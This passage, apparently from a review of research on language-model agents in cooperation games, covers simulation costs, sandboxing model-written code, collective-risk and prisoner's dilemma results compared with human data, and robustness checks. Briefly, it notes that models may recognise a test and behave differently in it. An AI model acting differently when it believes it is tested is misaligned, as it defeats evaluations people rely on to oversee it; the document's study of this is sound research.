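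Agents could also revise their programs from time to time, as they did between matches in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. If all 512 agents rewrote their strategies once per generation, with two calls each, a run of 2,000 generations would need about 2 million calls. That is over a hundred times as many as with the fixed library, but a fortieth as many as querying a model for every move.

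Running thousands of programs written by a language model is also a security risk. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues checked the code by hand before running it. Few teams could do that for 9,216 programs, so at this scale it is safer to run the code in an isolated environment without access to files or the internet.

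## How far do the results carry beyond the simulation?

A language model may write a strategy that differs from the moves it would choose one at a time, so even a small change of method can limit what a result shows. Suppose agents contribute 60% of the time in a simulated public goods game. That figure shows how often particular models contributed after reading particular prompts, but not what they were responding to. A researcher would need more evidence to conclude that these agents are cooperative in this game, that people would contribute about as often, or that agents built on the same models will cooperate when companies put them to work.

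### Do the agents respond to the game?

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a version of the collective risk game. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p.

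If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player loses all 40 units with probability p and so keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better on average only when p is above one half. When p is zero, contributing lowers a player's own payoff and helps nobody.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. The ordinary prompt mentioned a "climate account" and gave players no goal. Another version used neutral wording and told players that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions when all six players ran on the same model.

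| Model | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Ordinary prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

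With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss. Four also gave roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. A player who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably pay 20 units to remove a 10% chance of losing everything, but no attitude to risk can explain paying when the risk is zero.

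Stating the goal in the prompt stopped most of the contributions at zero risk, so the models had partly been filling in a goal that the prompt left out. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. When asked in separate calls which plan would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

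The models did respond to other players. When Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with the partners' behaviour, explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best reply, risk would have explained half of the variation.

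These results support the claim that most of the models tend to pay an equal share in this game, but not that they weigh the danger and cooperate to avert it. A researcher who tested only a 90% risk could easily have drawn the second conclusion.

### Would people play the same way?

Two populations can have the same average cooperation rate even if their members behave differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares language models with people on overall cooperation in each round, how much individuals differ, and how each player responds to its neighbours.

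The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on two networks. One was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, a player made the same move against all their neighbours. For every neighbour who cooperated, a cooperator earned 7 points and a defector earned 10. Neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a defector earns no more than cooperating.

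The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and chose Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its overall cooperation came closest to the human data. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and was about the same on both networks. They also ran a version with links that changed every round. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

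| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed links | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven network, fixed links | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, changing links | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, changing links | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The match in overall cooperation is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers picked the best of nine models. The agents also differed much less from one another than people did. If identical players each cooperated at random 29% of the time in a 50-round game, their cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, close to the 7 points for Llama 4 on the fixed grid. On the uneven network with fixed links, the agents varied nearly as much as people, but some of that variation may have come from their having different numbers of neighbours.

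Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also calculated how far individual cooperation rates would have to shift, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. On the uneven network with fixed links, the distance was 9.1 percentage points for Llama 4, but only 7.4 for imaginary players who all cooperated at random at the average human rate. The imaginary players had the right average by design, but a model that captured the differences between people should still have come closer to the human distribution.

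The largest errors were in how agents responded to their neighbours. On the fixed grid, after agents cooperated, their probability of cooperating again was typically about 40 percentage points away from the human figure for the same share of cooperating neighbours. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced this error to about 26 points. This also brought some of the totals closer to human results, but the remaining agents still followed a different rule from people.

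Such a model might be good enough to forecast average cooperation in a very similar game. It would poorly predict the effect of giving each person two more cooperative neighbours, because that effect depends on how people respond to cooperative neighbours, which the model got wrong.

#### A fixed depth of reasoning?

People also differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In the beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should name 33, one who expects others to name 33 should name 22, and so on down to 0. In the classic human experiment, people stopped at different steps and their average guess was about 37.

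*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the beauty contest, each size mostly chose one or two numbers. The largest chose 44.44 almost every time, whatever the temperature.

Teo also ran a ten-round public goods game with 360 combinations of model size, temperature, compression, training and wording. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas average contributions for each model size rose by 0.13 to 0.24. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it usually kept contributing when told it was the last round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and do not revise it during play.

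Steady contributions are weak evidence for this, because the agents were playing with copies of themselves. If everyone starts at 10 tokens and matches the group's average, contributions never change, however closely the players watch one another. When Teo asked the largest model what it would give for various group averages, it adjusted its answer about as strongly as people who match others' contributions. Scripted partners are a better test, and the newer models in Huynh and colleagues' study responded to them. In that study, Qwen3-235B also usually stopped contributing in the last round. A fixed depth of reasoning may therefore describe these small Qwen models better than language models in general.

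### Is predicting people the same as playing like them?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that this lesson does not justify replacing hand-written agents with language models, even though the replacement looks like another example of it.

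Downes and colleagues point out that in Sutton's examples, the old and new methods performed the same task. Chess programs based on expert rules and those based on massive search were both built to win. But a hand-written agent in a social simulation has something to gain or lose in it, while a language model was trained mainly to predict text and can describe a quarrel over fish without needing any fish. They call language-model agents "predictors, not parties", and argue that cooperation exists only among agents whose interests can conflict. They think this explains why Llama 4 could match the human trend without matching individual behaviour.

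Their own experiment provides little support for this explanation. In groups of four, 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro took materials from a shared stock for eight periods. In one version, the materials had no lasting effect on the agents. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period and left the game if the reserve ran out. To offset this loss over all eight periods, an agent had to take an average of (160 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents took too little and ran out.

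After the game, the surviving agents stated how much they would take for each amount that others might take. None planned to take the maximum whatever others took, whereas about 30% of people free-rode in a well-known public goods experiment. But that experiment used a different game, and Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their own game was not a dilemma. The code granted every request in full and always refilled an empty stock, so no agent could harm another or free-ride.

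The lasting reserve changed the plans of Llama and Nova agents. When others took little, Llama agents planned to take about 18 units with a reserve and at least 30 without one. This difference may show only that they did the extra arithmetic. A better control would display the same reserve but let agents continue after it ran out.

Language models can defect even when they have nothing at stake. Most of CoopEval's models, told to maximise their own points, defected when there was no mechanism. Downes and colleagues would say that those models followed stated incentives without having any of their own. But a model that reliably follows stated incentives may make the same moves as one that has its own. Downes and colleagues propose training agents on the consequences of their own play, and predict that only these agents will include free riders, conditional cooperators and punishers in the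 proportions found among humans.

Their practical advice does not depend on that prediction. They consider language models suitable for simulating how conventions or opinions spread. For cooperation, bargaining or punishment, they advise giving agents lasting stakes or making claims only about group totals. This seems sensible given the errors Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found in individual behaviour.

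### Running the same game with people

Published human data are convenient, but the payoffs or instructions often differ from those in the simulation, and models may have seen the results in training. A stronger test would be to record how the agents play a new game and only then recruit people to play it. Two open-source tools make it easier to run the experiment with people.

*oTree* (Chen, Schonger and Wickens, 2016) describes a Python platform that runs experiments as web pages. Each participant opens a personal link on a computer, tablet or phone, and the researcher follows everyone's progress live. The same experiment can run in a laboratory, online or in the field. The platform comes with dozens of sample games, including a version of the traveler's dilemma, also one of CoopEval's four games. Researchers can add programmed players (bots) to test the software or fill the other places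 in a game.

Empirica (Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues, 2020) is designed for many people interacting in real time. It divides each game into rounds and each round into stages, during which players can act continuously. A virtual lobby holds early arrivals until enough people are ready. The researcher lists the factors to vary, such as group size or network, and can save the whole protocol in a file that another team can load. Bots can play through every condition before any person does. Building the experiment requires some JavaScript. Almaatouq and colleagues say oTree is equally flexible but takes more time and skill to use, though they are comparing it with their own product.

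A researcher who has built a game in FAIRGAME or PettingZoo generally has to rewrite it for human participants, and small differences between the versions can spoil the comparison. The Python package botex avoids this by having language models read the same oTree pages as human participants and fill in the same forms. In the developers' published test run, bots completed a survey that included buttons and waiting pages for about ten cents with GPT-4o. Bots running on two different models both gave blue as their favourite colour and 7 as their favourite number. The example is trivial, but human answers would probably have varied more. The bots read only a page's text, so they would miss a payoff table shown as an image.

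*Artificial Effort* (2026) tests a cheaper way to connect models to oTree. oTree generates a task, a script sends its text and image directly to a model, and oTree checks the answer. The researchers ran each task 20 times per model. Each task had only one participant, so the study shows that the connection works but not how models behave in a game.

### What do games show about deployed agents?

If researchers want to know how AI agents will treat one another, it matters less whether those agents resemble people. The difficulty is getting from a small game to work such as negotiating a contract or sharing computing capacity. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published in November 2025, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that another prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help, for several reasons:

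- The games are too simple. Adding detail makes them more realistic, but then it is harder to tell whether an agent is uncooperative or just reasons badly.
- Wording that has nothing to do with the incentives can change what a model does.
- Classic games appear in the training data, so a model may repeat what it has read.
- Agents that are poor at pursuing goals may cooperate because they miss the advantage of defecting.
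- Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

A benchmark that only counts contributions can make incompetence look like cooperation. When there was no risk, Grok contributed 37 of its 40 units, the most of the five models Huynh and colleagues tested, but it also earned the least. A later version that is better at pursuing its own payoff might stop contributing altogether.

Most of the models in CoopEval identified the advantage of defecting, so weak strategic ability is already less of an obstacle than Tilli suggests. Models' recognition of the game is a harder problem. Gemini identified the prisoner's dilemma in CoopEval despite neutral labels, and a researcher cannot tell from the moves alone whether recognition changed them.

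The objections weaken good results more than bad ones. If agents repeatedly fail to cooperate in a simple game where cooperation would benefit them, a developer has a reason to look for the same problem in a product. Success in that game is much less reassuring, especially if every player was a copy of the same model. In Huynh and colleagues' study, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When Qwen replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. The others usually failed because Qwen skipped the last payment, and an equal split leaves no margin for a missed one.

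#### Measuring properties of agents

Tilli proposes studying the characteristics that produce cooperation or conflict. Her list, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, has five groups:

| Group | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Will the agent help others at a cost to itself? |
| Modelling itself and others | Can it predict how another agent will respond? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep promises that have become costly? |
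| Norms | Does it act against agents that break them? |
| Strategy | How easily can others exploit it? |

Researchers would have to learn how each property affects interactions between agents, and measure how strongly a given agent has it. They can test a property such as keeping promises in many unrelated tasks, some of which may not look like tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists this kind of measurement as a high priority for the foundation's grants. It distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to.

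Researchers would then use simulation to check predictions. Suppose tests show that an agent keeps its promises even when doing so lowers its payoff, but expects strangers to defect. A researcher could predict that two such agents will cooperate if they can exchange promises and defect if they cannot, and then run the game both ways. If the prediction fails, either the measurements are wrong or the list leaves out a property that matters.

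The proposal still relies partly on games. Tilli's example of a property that affects outcomes is universalisation, and the evidence for it comes from GovSim, a simulated dilemma. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact, so measuring them will require some form of interaction. Tests of single properties can also mislead. Three of Huynh and colleagues' models answered questions about payoffs correctly but did not act on those answers, so a questionnaire would have overestimated how well they respond to incentives. Tilli also acknowledges that the properties overlap and that an agent may show one in some groups but not in others.

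### Checks a framework can build in

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that stronger claims need stronger checks. Exploring an idea needs the least, evidence about a mechanism needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) offers a form for planning such checks. Researchers write down their claim and how widely it is meant to apply, list the changes they will test, and mark each as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour they are modelling. In a public goods game, the list might include:

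| Change | Relevant to the claim? | What it means if the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Players can talk | Yes | The claim holds only with or without discussion |
| A higher return on contributions | Yes | The claim holds only for some incentives |
| The prompt lists the moves in a different order | No | The result depends on how the researcher built the simulation |
| The model's numbers are stored less precisely | No | The same |

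Rewording is easy to automate in a framework like FAIRGAME, which keeps the wording in a separate template. A researcher can write several templates that state the same rules and treat the choice of template as one more setting. In Huynh and colleagues' study, one rewording cut Grok's average contribution from 35 units to 21 and left the other four models' contributions almost unchanged. Deleting two hints about an equal split raised Qwen's average contribution from 18 to 35.

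Researchers should check whether neutral labels influence the agents' choices. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the moves GREEN and BROWN to make the prisoner's dilemma less recognisable, and GREEN meant cooperation. Green may still sound like the better choice, so a framework should let researchers swap the labels.

Scripted players can show whether the code implements the intended game. If one script takes as much as it can and the others' payoffs never fall, the game is not a commons dilemma. This test would have exposed the flaw in Downes and colleagues' experiment before they ran 540 agents. It also helps to include a condition in which cooperation benefits nobody, such as the zero-risk games.

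To support claims about people, a framework could store human data with each game and compare models with people on averages, differences between individuals, and responses to other players. Identical players that choose at random would be a useful minimum standard for the models to beat. The people and models need to play with the same payoffs and information, or a difference in the game may look like a difference between people and models.

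Because some model names always refer to the newest version, a framework should record the exact version and every setting. For open models, those settings include compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In Teo's beauty contest, the 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when compressed to four bits per number, 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. Someone who tested only the four-bit version might have taken its low guess as a sign of very deep reasoning.

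Full logs should contain each prompt, the unedited reply, the move the code extracted from it, and the resulting payoffs. Other researchers can then correct a parsing error or try a new measure without paying to run the games again. Huynh and colleagues used their logs to ask what would have happened if Qwen had not skipped its final payments. With those payments changed from 0 to 2 and every other move kept the same, 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded. Only new games could show whether the other players would have made the same moves if Qwen had paid.
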